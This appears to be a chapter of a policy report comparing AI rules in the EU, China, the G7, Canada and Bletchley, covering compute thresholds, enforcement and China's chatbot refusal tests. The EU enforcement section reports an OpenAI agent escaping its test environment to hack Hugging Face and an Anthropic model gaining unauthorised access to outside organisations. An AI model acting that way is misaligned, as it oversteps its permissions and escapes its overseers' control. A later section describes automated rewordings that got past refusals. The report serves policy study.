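| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attackers | No | No | Yes |

The first four come from the European Commission's *Article 53*. The technical documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The developer gives it to the authorities only when they ask, so the public may never see it. The firm in Lyon gets separate information, which has to be good enough for it to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet its own duties.

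EU copyright law generally lets companies copy material from the web for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. The copyright policy must ensure that the developer finds and respects such reservations. The public summary follows a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Outsiders could have learned from such a summary which image generators had used LAION-5B, but not that the dataset contained links to abuse images.

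*Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the legal text, lists adversarial testing, also called red teaming, among the second tier's duties. On the same page, the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

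The examples in the Act's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. This list is much broader than the catastrophes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies. It might cover a model that let anyone flood an election with convincing fakes, though hardly a single fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs. In August 2026 the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave a shorter list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

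### Where the EU drew its lines

The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The imaginary model that could help a biology student make a pathogen, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, would not have been covered by the American reporting rule, but in the EU its developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risk.

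Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the upper tier. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can move a model that falls below the threshold into the upper tier, either on the advice of a panel of scientists or on its own initiative. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. On paper, this deals with efficient training methods better than the American order did. The Commission must also amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and it describes the threshold as "currently under review".

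The Act defines the lower tier, general-purpose models, only in words, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

Open-source developers got a partial exemption. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. They can then skip the two kinds of documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. This makes sense, because nobody can tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on.

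The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, so it is not exempt, whatever its licence. The duties are poorly suited to downloadable models, because the developer may never hear of an incident it is supposed to report.

### From the deal to the law

The December 2023 agreement was a political outline. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) called it provisional, and the Council did not add the full compromise text to that announcement until 2 February 2024. The Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

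The final law kept the two tiers, but some details differ from the announcements. In December the Parliament listed reports on energy efficiency among the duties for models with systemic risk. The final law put energy use into the technical documentation, so developers of ordinary models have to record it too, unless they are exempt as open source. The Parliament had also mentioned codes of practice only for models with systemic risk. Article 53 lets every developer of a general-purpose model rely on one until European standards exist, so if anything, supporters of codes gained a little ground after the deal.

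### The code of practice

According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU published the code in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began, after a drafting process with nearly 1,000 participants. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

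The code's third chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks for dangerous models, but adds oversight by the Commission. A signatory has to write such a framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and hold back any model that exceeds that limit. Each company sets its own limit, so the code leaves a good deal to its judgement. A signatory also has to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of it.

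About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, Kroet (2025) reported. Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

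Unlike a company that refused to make a promise at the White House, Meta has the same legal duties as the code's signatories even though it refused to sign. It must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, which means less paperwork and more predictability for them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi adds that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

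### A year of duties without penalties

From 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026 companies had duties that nobody could enforce. In March 2026 an official at the AI Office complained that the larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including through the compulsory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The complaint came from one official, who named no companies, but it suggests that for some developers a law without penalties worked much like a voluntary commitment. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

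The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A request for information must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 91*).

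The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. He had found the office very cooperative until then. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra ones.

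Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the two companies volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act deals mainly with models on the EU market, and a company may be testing an unreleased model.

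So far the Commission has threatened stronger measures than it has taken. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary, and to build the capacity to check what companies declare about their own models.

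That capacity is small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommended in a report that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Even so, a few dozen people can't examine every new version of every frontier model, so the Commission will have to trust much of what companies tell it.

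### What the omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act, through a regulation known as the digital omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission announced that the omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The firm in Lyon therefore has until December 2027 to meet the strict duties for its recruitment tool, while OpenAI's duties for the underlying model already apply. The rules for models took effect before those for high-risk uses, even though the Commission had planned in 2021 to regulate uses and had barely considered models.

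The two tiers for general-purpose models stayed as they were. The main change is that the AI Office alone now supervises a system if the same company develops both the system and the model it is built on, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Without this change, 27 national authorities might have reached different conclusions about the same chatbot. There are some exceptions, such as systems that law enforcement authorities provide.

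The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, so there is no record of enforcement yet. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy of the regulation's preamble, explains that the ban covers systems intended to make such images, like apps that undress people in photographs. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards to prevent it, which could include a general chatbot like Grok.

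The preamble suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs with classifiers. OpenAI used versions of all of these for DALL·E 3 in 2023. The safeguards must be in line with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. For these two kinds of image, the EU has brought back something close to the duty the Parliament wanted in June 2023.

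The rules are harder to apply to downloaded models. The developer must account for users who get around a safeguard without significant technical modification, so it may not be responsible for someone who retrains the model to remove one. The Act's ban on using such systems doesn't cover that person either if the use is personal and non-professional, though they may still be breaking other laws, including criminal law.

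## How did China test what a chatbot says and refuses to say?

China had binding rules on generative AI almost four months before the EU agreed on its own. Since 15 August 2023, any company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China has been responsible for what the chatbot writes. That October, a standards committee proposed testing whether a chatbot refuses at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The proposal covered discrimination, privacy and copyright as well as politics, but was stricter on politics than on privacy or copyright. Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, although nobody has shown how much of the difference is due to these rules.

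### What the Interim Measures required

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and six other regulators issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, so a university or company that only develops a model or uses one internally is exempt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* lists this clearer scope among the main changes from an earlier draft.

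Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of values. It bans content that:

- incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- endangers national security or harms the nation's image
- promotes separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability
- promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred
- is violent, obscene, or false and harmful.

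The same article tells providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and protect people's privacy and reputation.

Under Article 9, a provider has the legal responsibilities of a producer of online content, so Chinese law treats it more like a publisher than a platform that carries other people's posts. If a chatbot writes an essay calling for Tibet's independence, for example, Article 14 requires the provider to stop and remove the output, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter to the regulators. If the provider finds users doing something illegal with the chatbot, it must act against them, keep the records and report that too.

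Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to assess the service's security and file details of its algorithms with the CAC before launch. The phrase roughly means services that could influence public opinion or help people act together. In practice the filing works as a licence. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, count 238 services that completed it in 2024. By November 2025 the total was 611 services and 306 apps, according to the think tank CEIAS.

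A provider that breaks the rules can face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws or be ordered to suspend the service. But the Interim Measures don't specify how a company can tell before launch whether its chatbot is acceptable.

### The October 2023 tests

The standards committee TC260 published its answer on 11 October 2023, as a draft for comment. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company would check its service against every clause and submit the results with its filing. The person legally responsible for the company and the managers in charge of the assessment and its legal side would have to sign the report. The main tests follow the model from its training data to its answers:

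1. **Sources.** The company checks each source of training data. If more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", an official term for 20 kinds of online content, the company must blacklist the source.
2. **Training data.** The company filters what is left, then checks at least 4,000 random items by hand. At least 96% must be free of the 31 risks that the draft lists. A second check, with keywords and classifiers, covers at least a tenth of the data and has a pass mark of 98%.
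3. **Answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts a random 1,000 or more to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 risks. The company has to reach that mark three times, with human reviewers, keywords and a classifier as the judge.
4. **Refusals.** The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. It draws 300 or more from each set and counts the refusals.

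The 31 risks fall into five classes, and the draft sets a minimum number of questions for each risk in the test of answers. It requires 50 for each risk in the first two classes and 20 for each of the others:

| Class | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harming the state's image, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
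| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, defamation, using someone's likeness | 140 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870 or more.

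Much of the list overlaps with American and European measures. The companies at the White House had also promised to look for bias and protect privacy, and the EU requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy. A fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs could fall under at least three of the Chinese risks: false information, defamation and the use of a likeness. The political items in the first class have no counterpart in the White House commitments or the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

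The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that refused anything about China could therefore pass the first refusal test but would fail the second. However, the chatbot can't answer these questions freely, because an answer about Chinese history that harmed the state's image would count against it in the test of answers.

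### What the pass marks allowed

If a model is asked 300 forbidden questions, it must refuse at least 285 (95%) to pass. If it is asked 300 permitted questions, it can refuse no more than 15 (5%).

A sample of 300 is small enough for luck to matter. Suppose a chatbot would refuse 93% of all the forbidden questions that the company might ask, so it ought to fail. If the questions are independent, its chance of refusing at least 285 out of 300 is the sum, for *k* from 285 to 300, of

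C(300, *k*) × 0.93^*k* × 0.07^(300 − *k*),

where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions it refuses. The sum is about 10.3%. The same calculation for other refusal rates gives:

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing with 300 questions |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 97% | 98% |

The test is therefore fairly good at catching a chatbot well below the threshold. A chatbot exactly at the threshold would fail 43% of the time, so its company has good reason to aim higher. The company could also draw a new sample after a failure. If nobody tracked the retries, a chatbot with a true rate of 93% would have about a 42% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

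These chances assume a very large set of questions. If the company has written only the minimum of 500, and its chatbot refuses 465 of them, a sample of 300 covers most of the set and the chance of passing by luck falls to around 3%. But such a small set is less representative of the questions real users will ask.

The 90% pass mark for answers has a bigger weakness, because it applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. In a set of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 140 on other people's rights, those questions make up 7%. A model could invade someone's privacy or defame someone in every one of those answers and still usually pass if it did well on the rest. It could not do the same with core socialist values, because the minimum of 400 questions is 20% of the set.

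### A measurable standard, or mainly censorship?

The best argument for the Chinese tests is that they have pass marks, unlike the White House promises and the American executive order. TC260 limited false refusals as well as forbidden answers. Whatever one thinks of the forbidden questions, setting both limits addresses the trade-off in any chatbot filter between blocking too little and blocking too much.

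The scores are less exact than they look. Each company writes its own questions, so two companies that score 96% may have passed very different tests. Someone also has to make a political judgement about whether an answer "harms the image of the state".

The case that the tests are mainly censorship rests on the draft's stricter requirements for political content. In *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on a later version, Bit Wise points out that the forbidden keywords and the questions a model should refuse have to cover only the first two classes of risk, politics and discrimination. The keyword list needs at least 200 entries for each political risk, but only 100 for each kind of discrimination. Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the "bottom line". Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, likewise write that the Interim Measures are particularly concerned with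 the safety and security of information content.

Bit Wise also notes that the tests use plain questions. They don't require red teaming, so a chatbot could pass and still give a forbidden answer to somebody who put the question inside a story. That gap would be strange in a standard meant mainly to stop weapons or malware, because people who want those things will try more than one wording. It matters less for censorship, which can work well enough if most people get a refusal and give up.

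Both descriptions seem right. The rules on personal data and copyright are detailed, and a Western regulator might well borrow the cap on false refusals. But if a company meets only the committee's minimums, its chatbot can fail a larger share of the privacy questions than of the political ones and still pass.

Companies test their chatbots first. They may hire an outside assessor to do this, but Bit Wise reports that almost none had done so. The authorities then run their own tests before a launch, and provincial offices of the CAC often demand scores above the published minimums. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97% and to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000.

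In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that officials had required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to take part in a review and had put batches of questions to their models (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*). Many of the questions were politically sensitive, and *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) reports that some were about President Xi Jinping. The committee's pass marks are public, but the questions in the government's test, which matters more, are not.

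Regulators may find it harder to check the training data. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could use forbidden data and hide it. Alibaba publicly asked for looser rules on data and offered stricter control of outputs in exchange.

### From the draft to the national standard

TC260 finished the document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, on 29 February 2024. The final version kept the 31 risks and all the main pass marks, but turned some details, such as the minimum of 2,000 questions, into recommendations. It added that companies should update their test questions every month and their keywords every week. Companies also had to act against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending their service.

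The most unusual addition to the October draft was a sentence in which TC260 told providers to watch the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. These dangers are similar to those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 policies, but TC260 attached no test, threshold or required response to them.

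China turned the document into a national standard in 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November of that year, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business were among the organisations that drafted it. The three versions compare as follows:

| | October 2023 draft | February 2024 document | Standard in force since November 2025 |
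|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on bad material in a data source | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Refusal tests, 95% and 5% | Required | Required | In an appendix of reference methods |
| Deception, self-replication and weapons | Not mentioned | One sentence of caution | Not mentioned |
| Building on another company's model | Only if it is on file with the regulator | Only if it is on file with the regulator | No such rule |
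| Chips | Not mentioned | Assess whether supply is secure | Not mentioned |
| Users who keep entering forbidden material | Not mentioned | Act after three times in a row or five in a day | Act after a number that the provider sets |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Check regularly |
| Models that run on a phone or other device | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Keyword checks, logs and updates |

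The new standard also requires test questions in every language and medium that a service supports. This closes a gap, since a chatbot may refuse a question in Chinese but answer it in English.

Dropping the sentence on deception and weapons probably changed little in practice, because nothing had depended on it, but it shows that the committee chose to develop the tests of content rather than the warning about more capable AI. The refusal tests lost some formal weight when they moved to an appendix, but they kept the same numbers, and an assessor who follows the appendix would still fail a chatbot that misses them.

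A national standard of this type is a recommendation, not law, but Bit Wise expected it to become binding in practice because companies need to pass the filing. CSET, the American research centre that translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, was less sure that the authorities could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing so hard and releasing new models so quickly.

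The CAC enforces the rules on content. Pan and Xu note that during a 2025 campaign it praised companies for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material more accurately. A 2026 campaign targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content, and harm to children. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the providers of Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and other chatbots had tightened their review of training data and outputs.

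### How Chinese models behave

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, generally in 100 separate conversations for each model. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused about 60% (BaiChuan), 36% (DeepSeek), 32% (Ernie Bot) and 10% (ChatGLM) of the time. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

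The Chinese models also gave more false answers in some cases. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models whose accuracy the researchers measured. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Unlike a refusal, an answer like this doesn't show the user that something is missing.

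Pan and Xu looked for other explanations. If the Chinese models had refused only because they learned from censored Chinese text, the gap should have been much smaller in English, but language made much less difference than the model's country of origin. The gap was far smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not just more cautious or less capable in general. The version of ChatGLM with the lowest refusal rate came out before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic background might also explain the result. The researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

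Training data may still explain part of what Chinese models say. Even American models have absorbed some official Chinese language, though no law requires it. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Claude Opus and others could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

Pan and Xu found no refusal rate close to 95%, but the companies may still have met the standard. The companies' own forbidden questions may be more extreme than the researchers' questions, and a model can acceptably answer a sensitive question by repeating the official position. The researchers also reached the models through programming interfaces, which may not apply all the filters of the finished chatbot.

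Those filters can account for much of the censorship. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*) asked five Chinese chatbots 80 sensitive questions in English and two forms of written Chinese, and intercepted the traffic between the chatbots and their own browsers. The services blocked some questions before the model answered, and others during the web search or while the answer was appearing. Four of the five blocked the same questions very consistently before the model answered, but the blocking of answers was much more erratic. Sometimes nearly the whole answer reached the user's computer before an error message replaced it, which shows that the service had censored a question the model did not refuse.

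The most revealing experiment is by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In English, the explicit refusal rates were:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
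|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

One of the Chinese models, Kimi, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but it refused to do the same for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion. Across all the places, the four Chinese models refused about 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together. It also matches the Interim Measures' focus on "social mobilization".

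A chatbot can refuse 86% of lawful requests and still meet the 5% limit on false refusals, because the limit applies only to the permitted questions that the company has written. It can explain the Chinese constitution and describe a famous battle, pass the test, and still refuse to help with a petition in Shanghai. The limit therefore protects some ordinary questions about China but does little to protect requests for help with political activity.

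The size of the effect is uncertain. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in explicit refusals between China and the foreign country fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. One reason is that the models evaded more questions without openly refusing, doing so in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. In a separate comparison of harmful requests, the researchers found no statistically reliable evidence that the Chinese models as a group were especially strict about politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but warns that some apparent refusals only mean that the model doesn't know the person.

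Refusals are also easy to get around. Researchers gave the Chinese models another set of political requests, most of them the kind a would-be dictator might make. In 74.5% of the cases the models had first refused in English, they helped after an automated search found a new wording. The search could make up to 64 attempts per request, far more than most people would, and the researchers call these results preliminary. Still, a test made up of plain questions would not have detected the problem.

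The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run its own tests of Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In a later CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, but its results agree with those of the academic studies.

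How far this behaviour spreads abroad depends on where a company put the censorship. People who download a model's weights also get the refusals it learned in training, at least at first, but not the filters on the chatbot's website. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, trained on its outputs, answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

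## What did the G7 code, the Canadian code and the Bletchley summit ask for?

Canada, the G7 and the governments at Bletchley Park agreed to nothing legally binding and, unlike China, set no pass marks for developers to meet. The G7 code is the broadest. Canada's is clearer about each company's responsibilities when one builds a model and another runs it. The Bletchley summit asked developers for little in writing, but it produced government institutes that test models before release, and these have probably had more effect than either code.

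### The eleven actions in the G7 code

The leaders of the G7 (2023) called on developers of advanced AI to commit to the code on 30 October 2023. AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) reproduces its eleven numbered actions, which fall roughly into five groups:

| Subject | Actions | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
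| Risks | 1, 2 | Test the system at several points before release, then watch for flaws, incidents and misuse |
| Information | 3, 4, 7 | Publish a report on each significant release, share information about dangers, help users identify AI-generated content |
| Management and security | 5, 6 | Write and disclose policies for managing risk, protect weights, servers and datasets |
| Research | 8, 9 | Study safety and social risks, work on problems such as climate change and health |
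| Standards and data | 10, 11 | Help to develop international technical standards, check the quality of training data, protect personal data and intellectual property |

A good deal of this repeats the White House promises, including outside red teaming and bounties. The list of risks to test for is longer, however:

- easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
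- harm to health or safety, for example through control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction and harms up to a whole city, field of activity or community.

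The G7 code listed nuclear weapons, disinformation and events that set off chain reactions among its risks, none of which were in the promises companies made to the White House in July. The G7 also asked developers to keep records of incidents reported after release and to respect copyright, which the July promises had left out.

The G7's version of the watermark promise covers any content that a company's system creates, unlike the White House's, so fake letters about a politician's arrest should carry a mark, as should a fake photograph of it. But this applies only where marking is "technically feasible", and a company can easily argue that marking text isn't.

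The code also comes close to a ban, stating that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Taken literally, this is stricter than Anthropic's or OpenAI's current policy, because it makes no allowance for what competitors are doing. But nobody is assigned to decide which risks are substantial, and a company that wants to release a model will presumably judge that the model's risks are not.

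The G7 code does not define the "most advanced" systems it is meant for, and it has no compute threshold. Any organisation may endorse it, including a university or a charity.

### Who has reported, and what the reports show

Unlike the White House, the G7 governments promised to develop a system for monitoring their code, and they gave the work to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary scheme in which organisations describe how their practices compare with the code, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The first 19 reports appeared that April, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and there were 25 by the end of the year.

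On 19 November 2026 the OECD's public list had 60 reports from 44 organisations. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported at least once, but Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have not. The 44 also include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, so the total is a poor measure of how many leading AI developers take part.

The mixture is partly deliberate. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced a simpler form, especially for small and medium-sized firms, with different questions for those that develop models, build applications or only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to fill it in, but only about 20 of them had done so by 19 November. Mistral had not, and Amazon's only report was from October 2025.

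In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), the OECD analysed 20 of the early reports. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand a model's behaviour, but that they identified risks in very different ways. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed some of the variation to the form's loose structure, which the OECD has since tightened.

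The encouraging finding about risk methods is fairly weak evidence, because the organisations were reporting on themselves. The OECD publishes the reports without checking them, and warns that taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code. Reporting was also voluntary, so organisations with little to show had no reason to take part.

Hersey also noticed that organisations emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This was in September 2025, before anyone could enforce the EU's duties on general-purpose models. The prospect of binding rules may already have been shaping what companies did, so it is hard to tell how much the G7 code added.

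### Canada's division of labour

The company that builds a model is often not the one that offers it to the public. Canada's code of 27 September 2023 therefore distinguishes developers from managers, the organisations that run a system. The Government of Canada (2023) lists six outcomes that both should work towards:

- **Accountability:** organisations understand their role, manage risks and share information with each other.
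- **Safety:** they assess risks and put safeguards in place before launch.
- **Fairness and equity:** they assess and deal with unfair effects during development and use.
- **Transparency:** they publish enough for consumers to make informed decisions and for experts to evaluate how well they have handled the risks.
- **Human oversight and monitoring:** they watch how people use the system and update it when problems appear.
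- **Validity and robustness:** the system works as intended, resists cyberattacks and behaves in ways its makers understand.

A table then lists 18 measures for achieving these outcomes. For a system with restricted access, 12 apply to the developer and 5 to the manager. For a system open to the public, 16 apply to the developer and 6 to the manager.

Suppose a bank in Toronto puts a chatbot on its website and builds it on another firm's model. The bank is the manager, and the two companies would divide the main tasks like this:

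| Measure | Model developer | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Have a framework for managing risk and train staff in it | Yes | Yes |
| Share information with firms in the other role | Yes | Yes |
| Assess foreseeable harm, including misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce cybersecurity risks | Yes | Yes |
| Make clear that the chatbot is an AI system | No | Yes |
| Monitor the chatbot for harm after launch | No | Yes |
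| Build safeguards against malicious use | Yes | No |
| Test for bias and carry out red teaming | Yes | No |
| Get an outside audit before release | Yes | No |
| Describe the types of training data | Yes | No |
| Offer a free way to detect the model's output | Yes | No |
| Keep a database of reported incidents | Yes | No |

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can repay her mortgage early without a fee. The bank should have considered this kind of mistake before launch, and should be monitoring the chatbot well enough to notice it. It should then tell the developer, restrict what the chatbot may discuss, or both. The developer should add the incident to its database. It would be unreasonable to expect the bank to examine the training data, which it has probably never seen.

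The division is less convincing if the bank gives the chatbot only to its own staff. The code then doesn't require the bank to assess cybersecurity risks, although an internal assistant might well have access to customers' accounts. Canadian law may still require the bank to protect those accounts, since the code doesn't change existing legal obligations.

A bigger difficulty is that the arrangement works only if both companies have signed. The official list had 46 signatories in June 2026, including the bank CIBC and the model developers Cohere and IBM. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon had not signed. If the Toronto bank signed the code and built its chatbot on GPT-4, it would have promised to do its own part without any matching promise to Canada from OpenAI. OpenAI's promises to the White House cover some of the measures in the developer's column, but not an outside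 audit before release or a description of the training data.

In *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), the Government of Canada called its code a "critical bridge" to the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act was part of Bill C-27, which the government had introduced in June 2022 and which was before a parliamentary committee when the code came out. The bill died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills, but the code remained in place.

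### What the Bletchley summit agreed

The Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 produced two main texts, and China accepted only the first. That text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has the backing of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the EU. New Zealand joined a year later.

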